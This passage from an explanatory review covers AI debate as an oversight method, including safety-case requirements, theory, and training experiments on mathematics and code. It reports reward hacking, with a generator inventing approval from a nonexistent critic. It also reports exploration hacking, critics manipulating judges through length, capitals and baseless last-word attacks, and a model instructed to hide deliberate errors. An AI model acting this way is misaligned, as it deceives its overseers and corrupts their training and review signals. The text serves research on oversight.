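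The new guarantee holds for every question, and honesty is each model's best strategy whatever the other does. Li and colleagues also prove that no debate method can do fundamentally better than about $\rho^d$ queries if it treats human judgement as a black box, using verdicts without any information about how they relate to each other.

Developers can run parts of a program, test them and sometimes prove them correct. *Avoiding Obfuscation* suggests dividing the work between proof and debate. The generator would supply machine-checked proofs for precise claims where every detail matters, and debate would be used for claims that rest on many uncertain pieces of evidence. For the file function, a proof could cover which files it can open, and debate could cover whether the code will be easy to maintain.

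### What must hold besides the game

Good rules are not enough to make a trained model trustworthy. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, set out what else a developer would have to show. In a safety case, a developer argues from evidence that people can safely use a system for a particular purpose. This one covers an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it. Its four main claims are:

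1. Training has reached an approximate equilibrium, where neither model could do much better by changing its strategy.
2. At that equilibrium, the agent makes few mistakes.
3. Its error rate stays low in use, because debate training continues.
4. The setting can tolerate the errors that remain.

Buhl and colleagues say the argument is not strong with current techniques. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises alignment safety cases more broadly for justifying systems after they are developed, whereas established safety engineering considers hazards throughout a system's life.

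#### A good enough judge

Buhl and colleagues expect random errors by the judge to average out during training, but not systematic ones. They distinguish two kinds of systematic error: people may be wrong about the facts, and a model that imitates people may wrongly predict what they would say. Developers could measure human error with trial debates in fields with known answers, such as mathematics, but the results may not carry over to fields where the answers are unknown.

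Even a few errors by the judge in a debate can cause the learner to make many more. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) models debate as learning from a judge's verdicts without ever seeing the correct answers. It constructs problems where the learner makes at most $d$ mistakes if the judge is perfect, but at least on the order of $dk$ if the judge gives $k$ wrong verdicts. With $d = 10$ and $k = 20$, that is on the order of 200 mistakes. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees the correct answer after each attempt, $k$ wrong labels add only slightly more than $k$ mistakes. These are worst cases in which the wrong verdicts can fall anywhere, so typical training may go better. But a reviewer who always dismisses warnings about race conditions makes systematic errors, which are closer to the worst case than to random noise.

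#### Thorough exploration

A critic that never points out race conditions can't learn that doing so wins debates. It may never point them out because such comments are rare in its samples, or because it avoids making them so that training won't reinforce them, a behavior researchers call *exploration hacking*. Debate's guarantees assume that both models try as hard as they can to win.

Buhl and colleagues want evidence that the models are not passing up large rewards, but say nobody yet knows how to obtain it reliably. One of their ideas is to freeze the generator and train the critic further. If the generator's reward barely falls, that is some evidence that its strategy was already good. In code review, a large fall would suggest that its programs contained flaws the critic could have found earlier, or that the critic had learned to mislead the judge.

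#### Convergence

Training may never find a winning strategy, even if one exists. Irving and colleagues describe a possible cycle in which both models learn to be honest, the critic forgets how to expose lies because it no longer encounters any, and the generator then starts lying again and wins for a while. Training against a mixture of current and earlier opponents sometimes prevents this. The theory of prover-estimator debate assumes that the critic responds to a generator whose strategy is already fixed, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating the critic several times for each update to the generator.

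Competing may also be a worse way for debaters to learn than cooperating. Lechner and colleagues construct a problem that opposing debaters never learn, but that debaters learn after a constant number of mistakes if they cooperate to get the most information from the judge. Buhl and colleagues offer evidence that training can reach the equilibrium in a reasonable time, but it comes from games small enough to write out as a table, and they call it weak.

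#### A setting that tolerates errors

In Buhl and colleagues' safety case, a research agent works in an offline datacentre that developers reset after each run. A separately trained checker then debates the agent's finished paper several times, and the company uses the paper only if it passes every time. The safety case assumes that sabotage would take many bad actions, so continued training could correct the agent before it did serious harm. In a pull request for a bank's payment system, however, a single race condition could cause large losses before any further training took place.

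## Debate as a remedy: experiments

Most early experiments on debate tested whether it helps a judge choose between given answers. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) also trained the debaters. Two copies of a small Llama model argued for different answers to a question about a short story, and the judge could see only the passages they quoted. The judge's accuracy rose by 4 points as the debaters improved. Training a single model to argue without an opponent produced no such gain. However, the researchers assigned one debater the right answer and the other a wrong one, so the experiment couldn't show whether debate teaches a generator to give better answers. Experiments in 2026 let the generator choose its own answer.

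### Training one model to play both sides

Brown-Cohen and Kenton trained a model in the class of Gemini 2.5 Flash to play both generator and critic on mathematics problems similar to those of the AIME, an American school competition. The generator wrote a solution, the critic commented on it once, and a judge decided whether the final answer was correct. The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller model that was not updated during training. It gave eight separate verdicts on each debate. If six favoured the generator, the generator's reward was 0.75 and the critic's was 0.25.

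The judge could solve about 66 per cent of the problems itself. The generator started slightly below that level but soon passed it, so for most of the training a weaker model was judging a stronger one. The team had the true answers but used them only to measure progress and to provide the reward in one comparison run.

To measure how well the judge was doing, the team used the Matthews correlation coefficient:

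$$\text{MCC} = \frac{TP \times TN - FP \times FN}{\sqrt{A \times R \times C \times W}}$$

$TP$ and $FP$ count the correct and wrong answers that the judge approved, and $FN$ and $TN$ count the correct and wrong answers that it rejected. Under the root, $A$ and $R$ are the total numbers of approved and rejected answers, and $C$ and $W$ are the total numbers of correct and wrong answers. The coefficient is 1 for a perfect judge and about 0 for one whose verdicts carry no information. Plain accuracy would be misleading here because, if three quarters of the answers are correct, a judge that approves everything is 75 per cent accurate without being able to tell right from wrong. The team treated a falling coefficient as the sign of reward hacking.

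| What determines the generator's reward | Peak accuracy on held-out problems | After the peak |
|---|---|---|
| The judge, reading the solution alone | 72.6% | Accuracy falls |
| The judge, reading the solution and a critique | 74.7% | Accuracy stays near the peak |
| The true answer | 77.3% | Accuracy levels off |

Debate closed 2.1 points, or 45 per cent, of the 4.7-point gap between training on the judge alone and training on true answers.

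The two-point gain is small, and the evidence for it is weaker than the reported 99.9 per cent probability that debate had the higher peak suggests. That calculation treats several answers to the same problem as independent, which the paper acknowledges makes it overconfident. There were three runs without a critic, four with one and one on true answers. The difference after the peak matters more, because a developer without an answer key can't see when accuracy peaks, and with debate, stopping late reduced accuracy only slightly.

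#### What the generator learned on its own

Without a critic, the generator learned to insert remarks into its solutions as though the judge or an opponent had already checked and approved the work. About 90 per cent of its outputs contained such remarks by 30 per cent of the way through training, and nearly all did by 60 per cent. It also stated its answers with great confidence and sometimes claimed the problem was flawed. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

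One problem concerns a secretary who receives nine numbered letters during the day, each placed on top of the pile, and always types the top one. Letter 8 is done by lunchtime. In how many different orders could the secretary type the remaining letters after lunch? The generator answered 128, one order for each set of letters that might remain from the first seven, with letter 9 always coming first. But letter 9 may already be finished, or may arrive after the secretary has typed some of the others. If $k$ of the first seven letters remain, there are $k+2$ possibilities for letter 9, so the answer is

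$$\sum_{k=0}^{7} \binom{7}{k}(k+2) = 704$$

After its answer, the generator added several paragraphs of made-up approval, including a note that "Bob", its name for the critic, could find no flaws. This run had no critic. The judge repeated the generator's argument and approved the answer.

These tricks work on any problem, which helps explain why the generator picked them up so readily. The generator scored much better on its training problems than on new ones when its reward was based on the true answers, but the difference was much smaller when the reward came from the judge. Learning to convince a judge seems to carry over to new problems more easily than learning mathematics does.

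#### What changed with a critic

When training included a critic, the judge's coefficient stayed stable for much longer, and the generator did not develop the same tricks, though it still took shortcuts and occasionally called a problem flawed. The critic often conceded that a solution was right early in training, but rarely did by the end. In most runs it was instructed to be an "honest broker" and confirm correct solutions, but the effect of rewarding it only for rejections outweighed these instructions.

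Some of the critic's objections were valid. In one debate, the generator had to find the smallest value of an expression. It found a lower bound for one of the variables and assumed that the variable could reach it. The critic explained in a few sentences that it could not, and the judge rejected the answer. In another debate, the solution was sound, but the critic objected to how it handled a special case. The judge worked through the algebra and dismissed the objection.

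Brown-Cohen and Kenton also tried simpler remedies. Showing the judge two solutions and rewarding the one it preferred led to faster reward hacking. When the generator had to write short numbered steps, which should be easier to check, its accuracy peaked lower and then fell faster than with no remedy.

### Critics that fool the judge

The critic can exploit the judge too. In early runs with no length limit, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won on almost every problem, because the judge tended to believe whoever wrote more, and the generator's accuracy collapsed. The team then set limits of 50, 100 or 150 words, with a penalty for exceeding them. All the successful debates depended on these restrictions. Brown-Cohen and Kenton think that debate training produces a critic that fools the judge by default, unless developers restrict the players.

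A word limit reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Even the restricted critic used bold type and capital letters, and insisted that the judge reject a solution because of some catastrophic flaw. A limit also restricts honest criticism. A critic can describe the file function's race condition in 50 words, but it might need several hundred to explain how three modules interact to corrupt a database.

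The critic has an advantage because it reads the solution before choosing its attack. The generator has to write a solution that can withstand any attack the critic might choose. Brown-Cohen and Kenton see some benefit in this, because it pushes the generator to make its solutions overwhelmingly convincing.

In one version of another team's 2026 experiment, the critic had the last word. The debaters were copies of a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters, the judge was a much smaller Llama model, and the tasks were again competition mathematics. The generator answered, the critic commented, the generator replied and the critic closed. The critic learned to call the solution correct in its first comment and wrong in its last, when the generator could no longer respond. Its closing attacks were harsh and often baseless, and the judge rejected more and more correct answers.

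The generator's accuracy nevertheless kept rising. With the small judge, its final accuracy fell between that from training on the judge alone and that from training on true answers. With a judge as strong as the debaters, all the methods did about equally well. Each result comes from a single run. Brown-Cohen and Kenton say this model had nearly mastered its problems before training, which they think is why the other team capped the length of its reasoning.

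It may seem odd that a generator can learn from a judge that is getting worse. In this invented example, 80 per cent of the generator's answers are correct. At first the judge approves 80 per cent of correct answers and 40 per cent of wrong ones. Later, after the critic has learned to bully it, it approves 30 per cent of correct answers and 5 per cent of wrong ones. The share of verdicts that are right falls from

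$$0.8 \times 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.6 = 76\% \quad\text{to}\quad 0.8 \times 0.3 + 0.2 \times 0.95 = 43\%$$

Training still favours correct answers because they earn more reward than wrong ones. A correct answer is now six times as likely as a wrong one to win approval, up from twice as likely.

The critic's lies therefore harm training less than they would harm a reviewer deciding whether to merge a pull request. They become dangerous if they count against some correct answers more than others, as the false alarms did in the worked example of training on approval.

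#### Possible fixes

One proposed fix is to penalise the critic heavily whenever the generator can show that a criticism is baseless. Another is to have both sides submit closing statements at the same time, so that neither can exploit the last word. Neither fix has supporting results yet, and the critic may find another trick. With programs, unlike many mathematical arguments, the critic can also be required to supply an input on which the code fails, as in *RLAC*, and a computer can check the claim by running the code. That would prevent most false claims about wrong outputs, but it would also exclude complaints about maintainability, where debate is most needed.

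Even a critic that never lies may report a real flaw and fail to convince the judge to reject the code. Brown-Cohen and Kenton froze the generator and trained only the critic, using the true answers. The critic learned to say whether a solution was correct, and did this well. When its reward instead depended on the judge reaching the right verdict, it improved only slowly. They suspect that the judge was too erratic to learn from or too hard to persuade.

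### A weaker judge and a generator told to be wrong

Debate should matter most when the judge can't work out the answer itself. To test this, Brown-Cohen and Kenton turned off the judge's private reasoning and limited its replies to fewer than 50 words. Without a critic, the generator learned to fool this weakened judge faster than it had the normal one. Adding a critic slowed this, and letting the generator rebut the critique slowed it further. With the rebuttal, the weakened judge trained a generator nearly as accurate as the one the normal judge had trained with a critique alone. The rebuttal had not helped with the normal judge, whose verdicts stayed accurate without it.

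In the debates, the critic mostly bluffed, inventing quotations from the solution or falsely claiming that the generator had misread the problem. The generator replied in bold type and capitals and accused the critic. Even so, the judge paid better attention to the mathematics, and the generator's opening solution improved. Developers keep only the opening solution after training, so this counts as a success, but it is hard to be comfortable with a method that relies on such hostile exchanges.

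In another test, the team instructed the generator to give a wrong final answer and hide the mistake. At first it did so clumsily, making unexplained leaps in its reasoning and, in one solution, even mentioning that it was supposed to be wrong. Training gradually overrode the instruction, until the generator solved problems about as accurately as under normal instructions. This happened with and without a critic, although the critic again kept the judge more reliable. With the weakened judge, the result held even when the team also told the critic to mislead the judge. That critic, however, never became honest and kept inventing arithmetic errors.

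The team calls this a fairly mild stress test. The reward probably trained the generator to stop following its instructions because solving a problem is an easier way to win than defending a wrong answer. That explanation applies only to problems the generator can solve. An instruction is also much easier to train away than an aim the model learned in earlier training, especially if the model hides that aim while developers are scoring it.

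### Does the critic need training?

Arcadia Alignment, a research group that studies debate, used best-of-$n$ to test whether the critic has to improve along with the generator. Let $J(a,c)$ be the probability the judge assigns to answer $a$ being correct after reading critique $c$. In an ideal debate, the generator would choose the answer that best survives the harshest critique:

$$\max_a \min_c J(a,c)$$

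The group approximated this by drawing 50 answers to each question and 50 critiques of each answer. Selecting more strictly among the answers stands in for training the generator, and selecting more strictly among the critiques stands in for training the critic, so the two can be varied separately. A third round added 20 rebuttals to each critique, bringing the total to more than 50,000 model calls, at a cost of about $500 per question. Claude Sonnet 4.6 played both generator and critic, and a weaker Qwen model was the main judge.

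The questions came from LiveCodeBench, a set of competition programming problems; the ARC-AGI grid puzzles; and miniF2F, whose theorems the generator had to prove in the formal language Lean. On the programming problems, selecting answers by the judge's score alone raised approval but lowered accuracy. Adding a critique raised accuracy, and a rebuttal raised it further. On the grid puzzles, the judge's score alone was already useful for selecting answers, and adding debate turns helped. On the Lean proofs, a critique reduced the judge's errors, but a rebuttal lowered accuracy.

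Selecting the harshest critique instead of using an ordinary one made almost no difference to accuracy on any of the three. A follow-up analysis found that averaging the judge's scores over several ordinary critiques did help a lot.

Individual questions varied. On five of the ten programming problems, harsher selection did help, because it tended to pick critiques with a concrete counterexample. One problem asks how many steps a random walker needs, on average, to visit every point of a star-shaped network with $N$ arms of length $M$. The generator had guessed a formula that fitted the one worked example in the question:

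$$N M (NM + N - 1)$$

In a weak critique, the critic tried several small cases and found no failure, which left the judge 59 per cent confident in the answer. In a stronger one, the critic tried $N=2$, $M=1$, where the formula gives 6, and said the true value was 4, which reduced the judge's confidence to zero.

The true value is 5, because the walker reaches one end in a single step and then needs four more on average to reach the other. The judge correctly ruled that the formula fails for this input, but believed a calculation by the critic that was also wrong. A critic that made the same mistake about a sound formula might have been just as persuasive, which is a good reason to run counterexamples instead of trusting a model's arithmetic.

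#### Why the results disagree

Brown-Cohen and Kenton report that debates with frozen critics did no better than the judge alone, and sometimes did worse. They conclude that training the critic alongside the generator is essential. By contrast, in the best-of-$n$ experiments, an untrained critic provided nearly all the benefit.

Part of the explanation is probably that best-of-$n$ only chooses among answers that the generator already writes. If one answer in 10,000 contains a trick that fools both critic and judge, a sample of 20 answers has only a 0.2 per cent chance of including it. Reinforcement learning runs over many thousands of answers, rewards the trick when it appears and makes it more common on every other problem. An untrained critic could therefore be adequate at first but fail as the generator learns to give different answers, as the frozen critic in *RLAC* gradually did. Arcadia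 Alignment accepts that its method can't capture this kind of learning across questions.

The critics may also have started at different strengths relative to their judges. Sonnet 4.6 was much stronger than its judge from the start. The model in the Google DeepMind experiment began slightly weaker than its judge at solving the problems, but it played both roles, so training as a generator could also make it a better critic. A critic frozen at that starting level would have given the judge little useful information. The team did not test this explanation.

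The disagreement is also not well established. The runs with frozen critics were preliminary. The best-of-$n$ experiments covered 28 questions in the main analysis, and their error bars are consistent with a modest benefit from a stronger critic. To settle it, someone would have to start two long training runs on code with the same critic, freeze the critic in one and train it in the other, and compare the generators on hidden tests.

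### When a judge makes good use of a critic

Elasky and colleagues examined the judge's verdicts rather than training. Their critic reads a proposed answer and decides for itself whether to agree. They tested five pairs of models on competition programs and on grid puzzles from ARC-AGI-2. Each pair had a stronger debater and a weaker judge from the same family.

Debate improved the verdicts in three of the five pairs. In those three, the judge endorsed wrong answers 7.3 to 10 points less often than when the generator only defended its own answer, and it rejected correct answers about as often. This is useful in training, where false approvals usually do more harm than false rejections.

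Debate succeeded only in pairs where the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked what the critic said. In the two pairs where debate failed, adding a critic made the judge check less. One of these judges, gpt-oss-20B, did its own checking in 67 to 82 per cent of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16 to 31 per cent with one. It summarised the critic's opinion instead. A common rule of thumb is that critics will help when models are better at checking answers than producing them. All five pairs met that condition, so the rule did not predict which would succeed.

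*When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) added three pairs on competition mathematics and counted successes in five of the resulting eight. The table gives their macro-F1 scores. Macro-F1 averages how well the judge identifies correct answers and how well it identifies wrong ones, and a perfect judge scores 1.

| Task | Debater and judge | Answer alone | Answer and its author's defence | Answer and one critique |
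|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.846 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.773 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.752 |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.896 |
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.761 |
| Maths | Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.709 |
| Maths | gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.727 |
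| Maths | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.625 |

The count of five depends on comparing debate with an answer plus its author's defence. On mathematics, that defence misled the judge into accepting wrong answers. For a developer who already trains on a judge's approval, the column for the answer alone is the better comparison, and there the critique clearly helped in four of the eight pairs. Those four include only one of the three pairs tested on code. Its gain is smaller than it looks, because debate's advantage over the author's defence in that pair fell from 14 points to 7 when the judge had simpler instructions.

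Even good judges relied heavily on the critic. In the most successful code pair, the judge's recall, roughly the share of answers it classified correctly, was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. Part of the difference arises because critics tend to be wrong on harder questions. But Elasky and colleagues suspect that much of the benefit comes from judges accepting a better-informed critic's verdict without checking it. The judge and critic in each pair also came from the same model family, so the judge may have been especially likely to share the critic's mistakes.

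A reader objected that this is not really debate, because a critic that is allowed to agree with the answer has no need to look for flaws. The researchers accept that their version is not adversarial. The results therefore apply most directly to an AI critic that advises a reviewer, where nobody is training against the critic's verdict. A critic rewarded for winning would be a less reliable adviser, and a judge that accepted its verdicts without checking them would risk being misled.

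### People and weaker models as judges

The experiments above all used models as judges. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) also had people judge debates in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposing claims, one true and one false, about little-known developments in science and technology. About half of the participants held a mistaken general belief about the topic beforehand.

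Reading a debate raised participants' accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent. Participants who questioned a single model arguing for one claim did not improve. The study recruited 507 people but divided them among five experiments, so the main result comes from fewer than a fifth of them. Combining several participants' votes, weighted by confidence, gave an accuracy of 65.3 per cent.

Results for AI judges were mixed. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3 to 79.0 per cent, though this drop could be due to chance. The accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3 to 47.5 per cent. Larger panels of AI judges did no better than smaller ones.

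The contrast is less simple than the paper's title suggests. Several AI judges probably knew the facts from their training, which left debate little to add. GPT-5.2 was far more accurate than the people both before and after debate. When Carro and colleagues instructed Sonnet 4 to hold a false general belief, it judged 13 per cent of claims correctly before the debate and 8 per cent after it. It behaved much like the biased overseer in the Codenames experiments, which received accurate warnings and discounted them. The human results are more hopeful, since people with mistaken beliefs were part of the group that improved. But 57.6 per cent is a weak basis for a training reward, and judging a claim about supersonic aircraft is very different from reviewing a program.

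### From mathematics to code

None of the experiments on debate between a generator and a critic trained models on code. Some trained models on mathematics, and the rest used code without training any models.

| Experiment | Tasks | Training | Ground truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brown-Cohen and Kenton | Competition mathematics | Generator and critic together | Final answer |
| The Qwen experiment with a closing critique | Competition mathematics | Generator and critic together | Final answer |
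| Arcadia Alignment | Competition programs, grid puzzles, Lean proofs | None, best-of-$n$ only | Hidden tests, exact grids, a proof checker |
| Elasky and colleagues | Competition programs, grid puzzles, mathematics | None | Tests, exact grids, final answers |

Even the code in these experiments differs from what reviewers usually see. A competition problem comes with a complete specification, the solution is a single short program, and it counts as correct if it produces the right outputs. Hidden tests reveal some defects that a judge missed, such as a wrong result for an unusual input, but they would not reveal the race condition in the file function or code that is too tangled to maintain.

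Debates can expose defects in the tests themselves. Elasky and colleagues read transcripts from another coding benchmark, found tests that contradicted the problem's specification, and corrected the benchmark. This is encouraging for code review because it means critics sometimes raise real problems that the official ground truth gets wrong.

Debate did worst on the Lean proofs, which had the strictest ground truth because the proof checker rejects any invalid step, however plausible it looks. Rebuttals lowered accuracy, and letting the generator think longer worked better than adding a critic. The difficulty may have been finding a proof at all, and criticism does little to help with that.

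Scoring by final answers creates a further problem for code. In the Google DeepMind experiment, the judge was told to decide by the final answer alone, so a critic that exposed an invalid step was supposed to lose if the answer was right. A similar rule for code would favour a critic that ignored a race condition whenever the function returned the right output. Debate could then work as intended and still train a generator to write code with race conditions.

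Developers could tell the judge to count such defects, but they would then need a way to check its verdicts. For tasks without an answer key, Brown-Cohen and Kenton suggest measuring progress with a more powerful judge that plays no part in training. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, a judge used this way gave high scores to refusals that cited invented policies. Hostile tests kept out of training, such as a script that swaps a file after the program checks it but before the program opens it, would be a more reliable measure for the defects they cover, but none of these debate experiments used them.
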